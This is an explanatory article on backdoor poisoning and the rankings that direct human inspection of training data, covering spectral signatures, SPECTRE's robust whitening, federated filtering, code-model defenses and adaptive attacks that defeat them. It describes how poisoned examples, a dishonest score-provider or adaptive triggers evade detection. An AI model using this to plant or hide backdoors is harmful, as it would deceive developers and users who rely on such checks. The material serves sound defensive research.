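# Robust statistics, randomization and ensembles as defenses for rankings that direct human inspection

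## What is an inspection ranking, and how can it be manipulated?

An inspection ranking orders training examples, neurons or features by a score, and people use it to choose which ones to examine. They need a ranking because training sets can contain hundreds of millions of items, and a large network has more neurons than a team could examine in years. The number of items an auditor can examine is called the inspection budget. Items ranked too low to fit within this budget go unseen, so anyone who has hidden something in the data or the model has a reason to interfere with the scores.

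The items can be training examples. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, scored every image in a class by how far it departs from the class average along the direction in which the class varies most, and removed the images with the highest scores. The items can also be neurons. An auditor might rank them by how little they activate on ordinary inputs, on the suspicion that the least active ones have a hidden function. They can be learned features, which are directions in a network's activations that a second model has identified and that each seem to represent one thing. An auditor comparing two sets of prompts would start with the features whose activations differ most between the sets. The items can also be input features, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text, ranked by attribution, a score for how much each one contributed to the model's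 output.

### Backdoors and poisoned examples

Much of the evidence about these rankings comes from research on backdoors. A backdoor is behavior planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In one of Tran and colleagues' cases, the trigger is a single grey pixel near the bottom right of an airplane picture, and it makes the network classify the airplane as a bird. The attacker plants the backdoor by adding airplane pictures with this pixel and the label "bird" to the training set. Training examples that an attacker inserts or alters are called poisoned examples.

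An attacker needs few poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels, and Tran and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 poisoned images. The resulting networks classified 92 to 93% of ordinary test images correctly, as a clean network does, but assigned close to 90% of triggered images to the attacker's class. The share of triggered inputs on which a model does what the attacker wants is called the attack success rate. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports a rate of 100% for models of program code with only 1% of the training data poisoned. Testing the CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy on clean data would not have revealed the backdoors, which is why defenders search the training set.

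How easily a person can spot a poisoned example depends largely on its label. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, distinguishes dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker changes the label, from clean-label attacks, in which the attacker changes only the pixels and a picture of a dog is still labeled "dog".

The score usually comes from the network's representation of an example, which is a vector of internal activations. Tran and colleagues tried their method on raw pixels and it failed, because ordinary images of one class already differ too much from each other for a small trigger to stand out. The trigger did stand out in the trained network's representations, because it predicts the attacker's label very well and training therefore amplifies it. This helps the defender, but the network that supplies the scores was trained partly on the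 poisoned data.

### Recall and precision within the budget

Recall and precision measure how well a ranking uses an inspection budget. Suppose a class holds P poisoned examples, people inspect the top k, and h of those k are poisoned. Recall is h/P, the share of the class's poisoned examples that people inspect, and precision is h/k, the share of inspected examples that are poisoned.

Tran and colleagues' rule sets the cut at one and a half times the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender expects. In a class of 5,000 examples with 125 poisoned, a defender who expects at most 125 would take the top 188, just under 4% of the class.

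| Ranking | Poisoned among the 188 | Recall | Precision | Poisoned left unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 125 | 100% | 66.5% | 0 |
| Good | 100 | 80% | 53.2% | 25 |
| Random order | 4.7 on average | 3.8% | 2.5% | about 120 |
| Successfully manipulated | 0 | 0% | 0% | 125 |

Precision cannot exceed 66.5% here, because 63 of the 188 places must go to clean examples however good the score is. Recall also has a ceiling, which the attacker can lower by poisoning more examples than the defender inspects. If the class held 500 poisoned examples and the defender still inspected 188, even a perfect ranking would reach a recall of only 37.6%.

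To get the result in the bottom row, an attacker only has to make the poisoned examples score lower than 188 clean ones. The poisoned examples do not have to look normal, since they could all be among the most suspicious tenth of the class and still escape inspection. Filling the top of the list with odd but harmless examples would have the same effect.

Real rankings can give results close to that bottom row. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral ranking on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, with a budget of 135 inspections. For most pairs of classes, the ranking surfaced no poisoned images, and in the best case it surfaced almost half of them. A random draw of 135 images would have included about 17 poisoned ones on average. The defense was also given the class to search, information a real defender would not have. The paper attributes the failure to how little the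 poisoned images differed from the clean ones in the network's representation.

The recall a defense needs depends on the attack. In one of Tran and colleagues' runs, the removal step missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the retrained network put only 2.0% of triggered images in the attacker's class, against 1.2% for a network that had never seen a poisoned image, so 77% recall was enough to disable the backdoor. Other attacks require higher recall. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, cite a clean-label attack that works with 0.05% of the training set poisoned. With so few poisoned examples, a few dozen misses could be all of the poisoned data.

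### Who can move the scores

A data supplier controls the content and number of the training examples it supplies, and often their labels, but does not train the model or change the scores directly. Tran and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, and also assume that it knows the network's architecture and training algorithm. The supplier influences the ranking indirectly, because the supplied examples shape the representation from which the scores are computed. The supplier does not need a contract with the victim. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an earlier demonstration that someone could have gained control of 0.01% of a web-scale image collection such as LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of 400 million items, through expired web domains that the collection still pointed to.

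An attacker who trains the model controls much more. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) discusses the case where the attacker is a contractor hired to do the training. Abad and colleagues add the case where someone plants a backdoor in a model and then releases it for public use. In both cases the attacker sets the weights, which determine every activation and gradient. A defender can therefore run an untampered scoring program on the model and still get misleading scores, whether the items are neurons, input features, or training examples ordered by their estimated influence on an output. The attacker does not control the defender's own data, or the choice of score if the defender makes it after delivery.

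The third attacker is whoever computes the scores, who could be an outside auditor, a vendor of monitoring tools, or a colleague with access to the scoring program. Abad and colleagues list ways to insert a backdoor through data, code and model weights, but this attacker needs none of them and can simply hand over a list with one item moved down. Better statistics don't help, because the false list need not come from any statistic. The remedies are organizational. A second party can recompute the scores from the same model and data, or inspectors can take some items from outside the list. Most methods in the literature rely on the unstated assumption that the defender computes the scores, so they count as defenses only against the other two attackers.

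### Fixed attacks, adaptive attackers and Kerckhoffs's principle

A fixed attack is designed without regard to the defense being tested, while an adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack around it. In a fixed attack, the 125 poisoned examples land wherever the score puts them. An adaptive attacker chooses them so that they land below place 188. Miller and colleagues call adaptive attacks "reactive" and point out that the attacker has the advantage of responding after the defender has committed to a method.

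Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, regard tests against non-adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility". They were writing about inputs altered after training to force an error, where most published defenses had been broken soon after publication, but their argument applies whenever the attacker acts. Research on backdoors has only partly adopted this standard. Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the defenses they surveyed consider an adaptive attacker, roughly 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. In their introduction they write that this "almost never" happens, which their own count does not support. They also warn that considering such an attacker does not by itself show that a defense works.

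When deciding how much to assume an attacker knows, defenders usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a key becomes public. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this principle in 1883. For an inspection ranking, the attacker may know the scoring formula, the layer of the network that feeds it, the program code and the budget. The key might be a random seed, or the choice of one detector out of many.

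Carlini and colleagues count a secret as a key only if the defender can easily replace it when it leaks and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Randomness that the defender draws afresh at each use meets both conditions. A fixed random vector added to a network's output does not, because anyone who can predict the original output can subtract it to recover the vector. Data suppliers may have a similar way to learn a secret, since a supplier who delivers a batch every month and sees which items are rejected is in effect querying the ranking.

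*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) builds this assumption into its tests. In its adaptive attack, the attacker knows the classifier and both of the detector's feature extractors, and lacks only a fixed string of secret bits. The attacker can still guess how the defender might have generated the bits and plan for the whole range of possibilities.

Miller and colleagues partly disagree. They accept that an attacker may know the classifier completely but find it less plausible that the attacker also knows what detector the defender runs beside it. That may be true of a detector built in-house, but it is a risky assumption for published methods. Abad and colleagues found source code available for about 80% of the defenses they surveyed, and an attacker who does not know which one a defender uses can prepare for several.

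### Why the human check does not rescue a bad ranking

A mediocre ranking can do harm even when a person makes the final decision. People can only judge the examples they are shown, and a manipulated ranking shows them 188 clean ones. They may also fail to recognize a poisoned example when they see one.

Zeng and colleagues measured this before presenting Meta-Sift, their method for picking out clean data. They built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of the images in each set, using a different attack for each set. One attack changed only the labels, five changed only the images, and ten changed both. They recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labeling companies and assigned three to each set. Each annotator saw only one set, so none could learn from an earlier round. Annotators saw each image with its label and judged whether the image was clean and matched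 the label.

The annotators caught 91.67% of the poisoned examples in the label-only set, where the attack changed only the label. They missed 10.8% on average where the attack changed both image and label, and over 86% where it changed only the image (feature-only). Flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss about 90%, so the annotators did barely better than chance on feature-only attacks. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images, so about one in seven of the images they flagged in a feature-only set was poisoned, compared with one in ten under random flagging.

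Suppose such annotators receive the perfect ranking from the table, with all 125 poisoned examples among the 188. If these are clean-label poisons and the annotators miss them at the same rate, they will reject at most 17 and send about 108 back into the training set. Human inspection would then give a worse result than deleting all 188 unread, which would remove every poisoned example and 63 clean ones, 1.3% of the clean examples in the class.

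Poisoned examples that annotators miss can also weaken later defenses, because many of these use a set of supposedly clean examples as their reference. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that caught 99.95% of poisoned examples when all 100 of its reference images were clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned.

The study used a single dataset, a limitation its authors acknowledge, and the images are only 32 pixels across. The annotators had no access to the network's activations or other tools for examining images. A specialist with more time and better tools would surely find more, and Han and colleagues' method relies on experts who can verify examples reliably. But they also observe that this scrutiny takes the same effort again for each additional example. More careful inspection therefore means inspecting fewer examples, so the order in which examples arrive matters even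 more.

Four kinds of defense try to protect an inspection ranking. Robust estimates of normal data aim to keep a limited number of poisoned examples from distorting the standard used to score them. Combinations of different ranking signals force an attacker to hide the same item from several scores at once. Secret or random detectors and inspection orders, such as the detector with a changeable key in *The Taboo Trap* (2018), leave an attacker who knows the method unsure which version to evade. Mathematical certificates prove that an explanation, or the ranking it gives, cannot change if the attacker's alterations stay within a stated limit.

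## How does robust covariance estimation expose planted training examples?

One poisoned example may look like any other member of its class, but a group that shares a trigger shifts the statistics of the class. Tran and colleagues call the trace this group leaves in the covariance of the class's representations a spectral signature. The covariance is a matrix that records how much each coordinate of the representation varies and which coordinates vary together. A defender can use this matrix to compute the direction in which the class varies most. If the poisoned examples lie far out in that direction, the defender can identify them by their position. Often they do not, because ordinary images vary more in some other direction. Robust covariance estimation lets the defender correct for this ordinary variation while limiting how much the poisoned examples can distort the correction.

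### Ranking by the direction of greatest variance

The spectral signature method of 2018 uses only standard linear algebra. The defender trains a network on all the data, takes one class, and computes the representation hᵢ of each of its n examples. Subtracting the class mean m from every representation centers the data. The centered vectors become the rows of a matrix, whose top right singular vector v is the direction of greatest variance. Statisticians call this calculation principal component analysis, or PCA. Each example then receives the score

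score(i) = ((hᵢ − m) · v)²

which is its squared distance from the mean along v. The defender removes the top 1.5εn examples, where ε is the largest poisoned share expected. After doing the same for every class, the defender trains a fresh network on what remains.

Tran and colleagues also tried scoring examples by the length of their representations and by their projection onto a random direction, but neither score separated the poisoned images well enough to remove them. Projecting onto the direction of greatest variance worked better because a strong attack changes that direction. Adding poisoned car pictures to the cat class raised the top singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, but the second only from 892 to 1,031. The method also worked on a more varied class. In eight runs, Tran and colleagues planted poisoned cars in a "pets" class that combined cats and dogs, and the method removed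 every poisoned image.

### How far apart the two groups must be

A lemma in the same paper gives a condition under which the ranking is sure to work. Treat the class as a mixture in which a share ε of the examples is poisoned, and let Δ be the difference between the poisoned mean and the clean mean. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then there is a cut along v with less than a share ε of the clean examples beyond it and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples short of it. Removing the top of the ranking therefore removes nearly all the poisoned examples.

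The proof uses the fact that, along any direction u (a vector of length one), the variance of the whole class is the weighted average of the two groups' own variances plus ε(1−ε)(Δ·u)². When the condition holds, this last term is almost 6σ² in the direction of Δ, while the groups' own variances contribute at most σ² in any direction. The direction of greatest variance must then point roughly along Δ, and the two means lie at least 2σ/√ε apart when projected onto it. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, at most a share ε of either group lies more than σ/√ε from its own mean along this direction, so a cut midway between the projected means separates all but at most a share ε of each group.

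The means must be √(6/0.05), or about 11, standard deviations apart when 5% of the class is poisoned, and 15.5 when 2.5% is poisoned. Halving the number of poisoned examples raises the required separation by 41%, because a smaller group adds less to the variance of the class. A defense is therefore harder to guarantee against attacks that work with few poisoned examples. The finite-sample version of the lemma requires a squared separation of 10σ²/ε, or 14 and 20 standard deviations in these two cases. It also needs on the order of d log n/ε examples, where d is the number of coordinates in the representation.

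Tran and colleagues did not try to make the constants tight, so the ranking may work at smaller separations. A more serious weakness is that σ has to be large enough for the direction in which the class varies most, even when the poisoned examples differ from the clean ones in a direction where the class hardly varies.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a representation has two coordinates. Among clean examples, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 100 on the first and 1 on the second. Of the 5,000 examples in the class, 125 (2.5%) are poisoned. These have the same spread as the clean ones, but their mean is 6 units higher on the second coordinate. A plot of the second coordinate alone would show two groups that barely overlap.

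PCA sets v to the first axis, because the variance of the whole class is 100 along that axis and 1 + 0.025 × 0.975 × 36 = 1.88 along the second. The poisoned examples have the same distribution as the clean ones along the first axis, so removing the usual top 188 would catch about five of them, as a random draw would. The second axis would have the greater variance only if the attacker shifted the poisoned examples by more than about 64 units, and the lemma gives no guarantee until the shift reaches 155.

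The remedy is whitening, which rescales the data by an estimated covariance so that normal data vary equally in every direction. The result depends on which covariance the defender uses. With the ordinary covariance of all 5,000 examples, the defender divides the first coordinate by 10 and the second by √1.88, or about 1.37. Every direction then has a variance of exactly 1, so PCA can't single out any of them. Whitening has removed the extra variance that would have exposed the poisoned examples, because the covariance estimate included it.

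Using the covariance of the clean examples alone, the defender divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The variances are now 1 and 1.88, so the second axis becomes the top direction. The poisoned examples lie 6 standard deviations from the clean mean along this axis, and the 188 highest-ranked examples would almost always include all 125 of them.

| Treatment of the data | Variance, first axis | Variance, second axis | Direction PCA selects | Poisoned among the top 188 |
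|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.88 | First axis | About 5 |
| Whitening with the ordinary covariance | 1 | 1 | Arbitrary | Depends on chance |
| Whitening with the clean covariance | 1 | 1.88 | Second axis | Almost always 125 |

### Estimating the clean covariance from poisoned data

The defender does not know which examples are clean, so the clean covariance has to be estimated from the contaminated class. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses a robust estimator, whose error stays bounded when a limited fraction of the data is arbitrary. By contrast, a single example placed far enough away can change the ordinary covariance by any amount.

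The estimator comes from earlier work by Diakonikolas and colleagues and assumes that the clean data are Gaussian. It first splits the class into two halves, pairs each example in one half with an example in the other, takes the difference within each pair and divides it by √2. For clean data, these scaled differences have a mean of zero and the same covariance as the examples, so the algorithm can estimate the covariance without knowing the mean.

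It then tests whether the differences are Gaussian. The covariance of a Gaussian determines the variance of every quadratic expression in its coordinates. For example, if a coordinate has mean zero and variance s², its square has variance 2s⁴. In the two-dimensional example, the paired differences have a variance of 1.88 along the second axis, so their squares should have a variance of about 7, but the poisoned examples raise it to about 20.5.

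The algorithm searches for the quadratic expression with the largest excess of this kind. If the excess is small, the algorithm returns the current covariance. Otherwise it drops the points with the most extreme values of the expression and starts again. A similar filter then estimates the mean, using the fact that whitened clean data should have a variance of 1 in every direction. Points are dropped only to estimate the covariance and mean, and the defender later scores every example, including the dropped ones.

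Given on the order of d²/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, the relative error of the estimated covariance is on the order of ε log(1/ε) with probability at least 9/10, where d is the number of dimensions. The error does not grow with d, so poisoned examples cannot create a large error by adding small distortions across thousands of coordinates. Hayase and colleagues cite a lower bound indicating that no practical algorithm is likely to work with far fewer than d² samples. Another estimator needs only on the order of d samples, but its running time grows exponentially.

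### From whitened data to a ranking

Hayase and colleagues call the whole procedure SPECTRE. It starts from the centered representations of one class and projects them onto the k directions in which they vary most. The robust estimator then estimates their mean and covariance in this smaller space, and SPECTRE uses both to whiten each example into a vector zᵢ. It scores the whitened vectors and removes the 1.5εn examples with the highest scores, and the defender then retrains the network.

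Ranking the whitened vectors by PCA, as in the example above, turned out to be unreliable on real networks. SPECTRE instead uses a quantum entropy (QUE) score, adapted from work on robust mean estimation. Let S be the covariance of all the whitened vectors, clean and poisoned, and let ‖S‖ be its largest variance in any direction. The score is

score(i) = zᵢᵀ Q zᵢ / tr(Q), where Q = exp( α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1) )

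Here I is the identity matrix, tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries, and α is a setting the defender chooses. The name refers to an entropy term in the optimization problem that Q solves, and the method involves no quantum physics.

The matrix Q weights each principal direction by how far its variance exceeds 1, the level expected of clean data. A direction with variance λ gets weight exp(α(λ−1)/(‖S‖−1)). With α = 4, which Hayase and colleagues used throughout, the direction of greatest variance gets a weight of about 55, one with half as much excess variance gets about 7, and one at the clean level gets 1.

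At α = 0, all the weights are equal, and the score is the vector's squared length divided by k. As α goes to infinity, only the top direction v counts, and the score becomes (zᵢ · v)², the PCA score applied to whitened data. Both extremes failed in some of the tests, which used attacks with one, two or three trigger pixels. In the multi-pixel attacks, the attacker divides the poisoned images into groups, marks each group with a different pixel, and puts all the pixels on the test image. This spreads the signature over several directions and weakens it in each one.

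| Attack | Poisoned images | Missed at α = 0 | Missed at α = 4 | Missed at α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

Length is least effective against the weakest attack, because only one direction carries a useful signal and all the others add noise. In 60 dimensions, the squared length of a clean Gaussian vector averages 60 with a standard deviation of about 11. A shift of 6 in one direction raises that average by 36, a little over three standard deviations, but projecting onto that direction alone separates the groups by six standard deviations.

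Projection onto a single direction fails for a different reason when the attack is strong. Hayase and colleagues found that the 500 single-pixel images varied widely in many directions. The direction of greatest variance was 36 degrees away from the line between the clean and poisoned means, and the two groups overlapped along it.

### Choosing how many dimensions to keep

If the number of dimensions k is too small, the projection may discard the direction that separates the poisoned examples. A larger k can bring in directions in which clean representations have heavy tails, with far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce, and these distort the robust estimate. Hayase and colleagues found no single value of k that worked against every attack. Against 500 clean-label images made with a generative network, k had to be 55 or less. Against 31 images in a two-pixel attack, it had to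 be at least 85, although that attack was too weak to plant a working backdoor.

The defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned, so SPECTRE chooses k indirectly. For each candidate k, it runs the full procedure and removes the top 1.5εn examples. It then computes the covariance of the remaining examples, whitens the entire class with it, and takes the average QUE score. SPECTRE picks the k with the highest average because, if the removed examples were the poisoned ones, the remaining covariance is nearly clean and the poisoned examples stand out strongly against it.

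Across the tested attacks, this rule removed 98.2% of the poisoned images on average and 87.1% in the worst case. Choosing the best k in hindsight would have removed 98.6% and 90.3%. A fixed k of 20 removed 76.5% on average and none in the worst case, and a fixed k of 100 removed 86.8% and 4%. SPECTRE also used the same average score to identify the class the attacker had targeted, and it was right for every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time.

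### The CIFAR-10 results of 2021

Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with the PCA ranking of Tran and colleagues on CIFAR-10, using a 32-layer network. In the main experiments, the attacker added pictures of trucks to the 5,000 clean pictures of deer, each labeled "deer" and carrying a trigger. The trigger was a set of one or more pixels or a faint periodic pattern across the image.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Removed by PCA | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success, no defense | After PCA | After SPECTRE |
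|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 500 | 0.942 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 249 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.001 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 122 | 0.627 | 0.834 | 0.000 |
| Two pixels | 500 | 172 | 495 | 0.987 | 0.914 | 0.000 |
| Periodic pattern | 250 | 2 | 249 | 0.961 | 0.968 | 0.001 |

PCA worked against 500 single-pixel images but failed against 250, which fits the lemma's caveat about small groups. Against 250 single-pixel images, SPECTRE removed 99.6% of the poisoned examples (its elimination rate) and 2.5% of the clean ones (its sacrifice rate). Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92.5% and 93.5%.

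SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in the clean-label attacks that succeeded more than 10% of the time. In one of these attacks, 62 poisoned images were enough for a success rate of 85.6%, and PCA removed none of them. SPECTRE found none of the 15 poisoned images in the smallest pixel attacks, but those attacks did not work.

Attack success rose from 0.627 to 0.834 after the PCA defense was applied against 125 single-pixel poisoned images. Hayase and colleagues attribute such increases to the removal of clean images, which makes the poisoned ones a larger share of the class. Chance may also have contributed, since they trained each poisoned network once and retrained it once per defense. With 125 three-pixel poisoned images, PCA again removed none of them, yet attack success fell from 0.616 to 0.348. Moderate differences in these tables are therefore weak evidence, but a drop from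 0.880 to 0.001 is far too large to be explained by chance variation in training.

The researchers tested the argument from the two-dimensional example on real representations with an ablation, leaving out one part of the method at a time. All three versions below use the QUE score and choose k automatically.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed with robust whitening |
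|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Two periodic patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Clean-label, small perturbation | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

The paper's main results list 122 removed images for the 125-image pixel attack, against 124 here, and the paper does not explain the difference. Robust whitening matters most when there are few poisoned images. Ordinary whitening did better than the example would suggest, and it matched robust whitening against the clean-label attack. When all variances are equal, only rounding error determines the QUE score's weights, so the score probably acts as a roughly weighted length. A training example far from the mean can still rank high on length. But in the attack with two periodic patterns, ordinary whitening removed fewer poisoned images than no whitening.

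When Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks on nine other pairs of source and target classes, the results depended on the pair. SPECTRE removed at least 118 of 125 poisoned images in every single-pixel attack. With three pixels and 125 images, it removed fewer than half of the poisoned images in five of the nine pairs. It found none when the attacker relabeled frogs as birds or deer as automobiles, and only one when the attacker relabeled dogs as cats. In that last case, the attack succeeded 66.8% of the time after retraining. A larger poisoned group did not always help the defense. When the attacker labeled 500 airplanes as trucks in a three-pixel attack, SPECTRE removed 374 of them, and the attack still succeeded 57.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that in such pairs the network merges the clean and poisoned representations in an earlier layer than the one they examined.

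None of these attackers planned for robust whitening when they chose their triggers, although the multi-pixel attacks do exploit PCA's dependence on a single direction.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee for the robust estimator rests on three assumptions, and the CIFAR-10 experiments satisfy only one of them.

The clean representations should be Gaussian. Real ones are at best approximately Gaussian in the directions of greatest variance and have heavy tails in other directions, so k cannot be large.

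The defender should also know an upper bound on ε, which sets how much irregularity the estimator tolerates and how many examples the removal step takes out. Hayase and colleagues supplied the true value in their experiments. They found that performance changed little with the number removed, as long as SPECTRE removed at least as many examples as the attacker had planted. This finding therefore does not cover a defender who underestimates the attack.

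The number of samples falls furthest short of what the theory requires. The network represents each of the 5,000 images in a class with 4,096 numbers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the estimator would need d²/ε² images, or about 27 billion for ε = 0.025. Projection to 60 dimensions reduces this to about 6 million, still more than a thousand times the number available. The projection makes the estimate workable in practice, but SPECTRE's success on these data is an experimental finding that the theorem does not explain.

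The theorem also covers only the estimate of the covariance, and does not show that the final ranking puts the poisoned examples on top. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) supplied what it describes as the first theoretical justification for the full procedure. The paper assumes that clean and poisoned representations each follow a Gaussian distribution. It measures the distance ρ between their means after whitening with the true clean covariance, and requires that

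ρ ≥ c √(log(1/ε) + ξ)

where ξ, which must be below 1, bounds the variance of the poisoned examples in the whitened space. Given on the order of d²/ε³ samples, the poisoned share after filtering is then at most a constant times εᵐ, with probability 9/10. The exponent m can be any whole number, but larger values require a larger constant c. For m = 3, a poisoned share of 5% would fall to about 0.0125% times a constant that the paper does not specify.

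This condition improves on the 2018 lemma in two ways. It measures distance in units of the clean spread along the direction that separates the groups, so a large variance in other directions no longer matters. The required separation also grows much more slowly as the poisoned fraction shrinks. Going from 5% to 2.5% poisoned raises it by at most 11%, compared with 41% under the lemma.

The paper also proves that robust whitening is necessary in some cases, using an example similar to the one above but with many dimensions. The clean data vary widely in all directions but one, and the attacker places all the poisoned examples at a single point along that narrow direction. Without whitening, PCA selects one of the wide directions, where the poisoned examples sit in the middle of the clean ones. The filter then removes only clean examples, so the poisoned share goes up. After ordinary whitening,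 the top direction is random, and in a high-dimensional space a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the narrow one.

Two of the theorem's conditions do not match SPECTRE as Hayase and colleagues ran it. The proof covers only the limit α = ∞, whereas they used α = 4. It also requires the poisoned examples to vary less than the clean ones in every direction, but the 500 single-pixel images varied more in many directions. In that attack, the α = ∞ score covered by the proof missed 118 poisoned images, while the α = 4 score missed none.

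### Filtering while the network keeps training

The same 2022 paper tested SPECTRE in federated learning, where many clients train a shared network on their own data and a server combines their updates. The server ranks clients instead of images. Each client sends the average representation of its examples in the target class, and the server applies robust whitening and the QUE score to these averages.

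The filter failed when training ran long enough. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, the attacker controlled 15% of the clients, and attack success was 0.99 after 1,200 rounds despite filtering in every round. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.76. In what the paper calls backdoor leakage, the filter lets a few malicious clients through, and the network learns the backdoor from them over many rounds. Even with only 3% malicious clients, the attack's success rate approached 1 over 12,000 rounds against every earlier defense that the paper tested on EMNIST.

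The paper's remedy, called shadow learning, keeps the same filter but limits how long the filtered network can train. The server first trains a main network on all the data, even though it will learn the backdoor. Once this network has settled on the target class, the server estimates the filter, trains a second network from scratch on the filtered data, and stops that training early. When the main network predicts the target class, the second network makes the final decision. Attack success in the two cases above fell to 0.007 and 0.014, an improvement that came from how the server used the filter. An elimination rate that protects a network trained once may be too low for one that trains indefinitely.

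### Spectral rankings for models of program code

Images with a pixel trigger are an easy case in one respect, because every poisoned example carries a nearly identical mark. In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) studied triggers made of dead code, statements that never run or never affect the result. A fixed trigger is the same statement in every poisoned program, while a grammatical trigger is a different statement each time, generated from a set of rules. Programs poisoned with a grammatical trigger therefore share a pattern but no exact text.

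The original method's single direction of greatest variance was not enough to find the poisoned programs, so Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi scored each program on several top directions at once. They also had to find a representation that separated poisoned programs from clean ones. Word counts did not, and neither did the vectors that the network assigns to individual words. In a model that takes code as a sequence, the output of the encoder (the part that processes the input) separated them well. In a model that takes code as a syntax tree, the encoder output failed, so they used the weighted summaries of the input that the model forms before producing each output word. Each program has several such summaries, and they ranked it by the highest-scoring one. With these changes, they report finding almost all the poisoned programs.

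Later studies of code models commonly defaulted to ten directions and a removal share of 1.5 times the poisoning rate. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* evaluated this default by testing all 28 combinations of seven choices for the number of directions, two networks supplying the representations and two removal shares. It ran each combination against three kinds of trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. These settings use several directions but no robust whitening, so the results apply to the older method.

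By the paper's count, the default was not the best setting in six of the nine attack scenarios, though in one of those six both settings reduced attack success to zero. Some differences were very large. With grammatical triggers in 5% of the data, the attack succeeded 100% of the time after the defense with default settings and 4.29% of the time with the best setting. With triggers in 10% of the data, the attack still succeeded 99.02% of the time with the best setting.

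At a 1% poisoning rate, attack success averaged 10.8% across settings with ten or more directions and 97.8% across settings with three or fewer. The paper concludes that fewer directions work better at higher rates, but its evidence for this is weak. At 5%, the averages were 75.9% with few directions and 82.2% with many, each with a margin of error of more than ten points, and at 10% they were almost equal.

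A defender would find it hard to act on these results. The researchers identified the best settings by measuring attack success, which requires knowing the trigger, and the poisoning rate is unknown in practice. The paper suggests a rough way to estimate that rate. If an outside test set comes from the same contaminated source as the training data, a heavily poisoned model will do suspiciously well on it compared with published scores. Light poisoning doesn't raise the score noticeably, so the paper advises assuming a low rate when the score looks normal.

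It also argues that recall poorly predicts whether a backdoor survives. Across all settings, recall had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the defense's success, compared with 0.76 for the share of clean examples among those kept. Computing either measure requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so they are useful for comparing settings in research but unavailable to a defender in the field. The gap between the correlations is puzzling because, for a given poisoning rate and removal share, the two measures must rise and fall together. Yet at a poisoning rate of 5%, the paper reports correlations of −0.05 for recall and 0.57 for the clean share.

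A smaller test used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer code model, with 1% of the data poisoned. Using fifty directions instead of ten reduced attack success from 25% to 12.5% for triggers adapted to each program and from 100% to 50% for grammatical triggers. These round figures suggest that there were very few test cases. For fixed triggers, attack success stayed at 100%, although more than 99.9% of the examples the defense kept were clean. That percentage implies that the ranking removed about nine in ten of the poisoned examples, and the remaining tenth was enough for the backdoor to work every time.

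## What happened when attackers planned for the spectral defenses?

A spectral ranking can find poisoned examples only if the network represents them differently from clean examples in the same class. Ordinary backdoor attacks create this difference as a side effect, and a family of defenses assumes it exists. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) named this assumption ("latent" refers to the network's internal representation) and designed attacks to break it. In their tests, SPECTRE, the defense based on robust whitening, removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in six ordinary attacks, but only 6.9% and 0.0% in the two adaptive ones.

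### Why poisoned examples usually stand apart

Qi and colleagues give two explanations for the gap. A picture of a truck with a trigger and the label "deer" still shows a truck, so the network has to learn a signal for the trigger that outweighs everything else in the picture. Only poisoned examples carry that signal, which separates their representations from those of the rest of the class. The network may also learn the trigger as a separate shortcut, fitting the poisoned examples without using what the pictures show. Nothing in training then moves their representations toward those of real deer.

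Both explanations describe tendencies of training that an attacker might be able to change. If that happens, the theory behind SPECTRE offers no protection, because an accurate covariance estimate helps only if the poisoned examples lie far from the clean ones.

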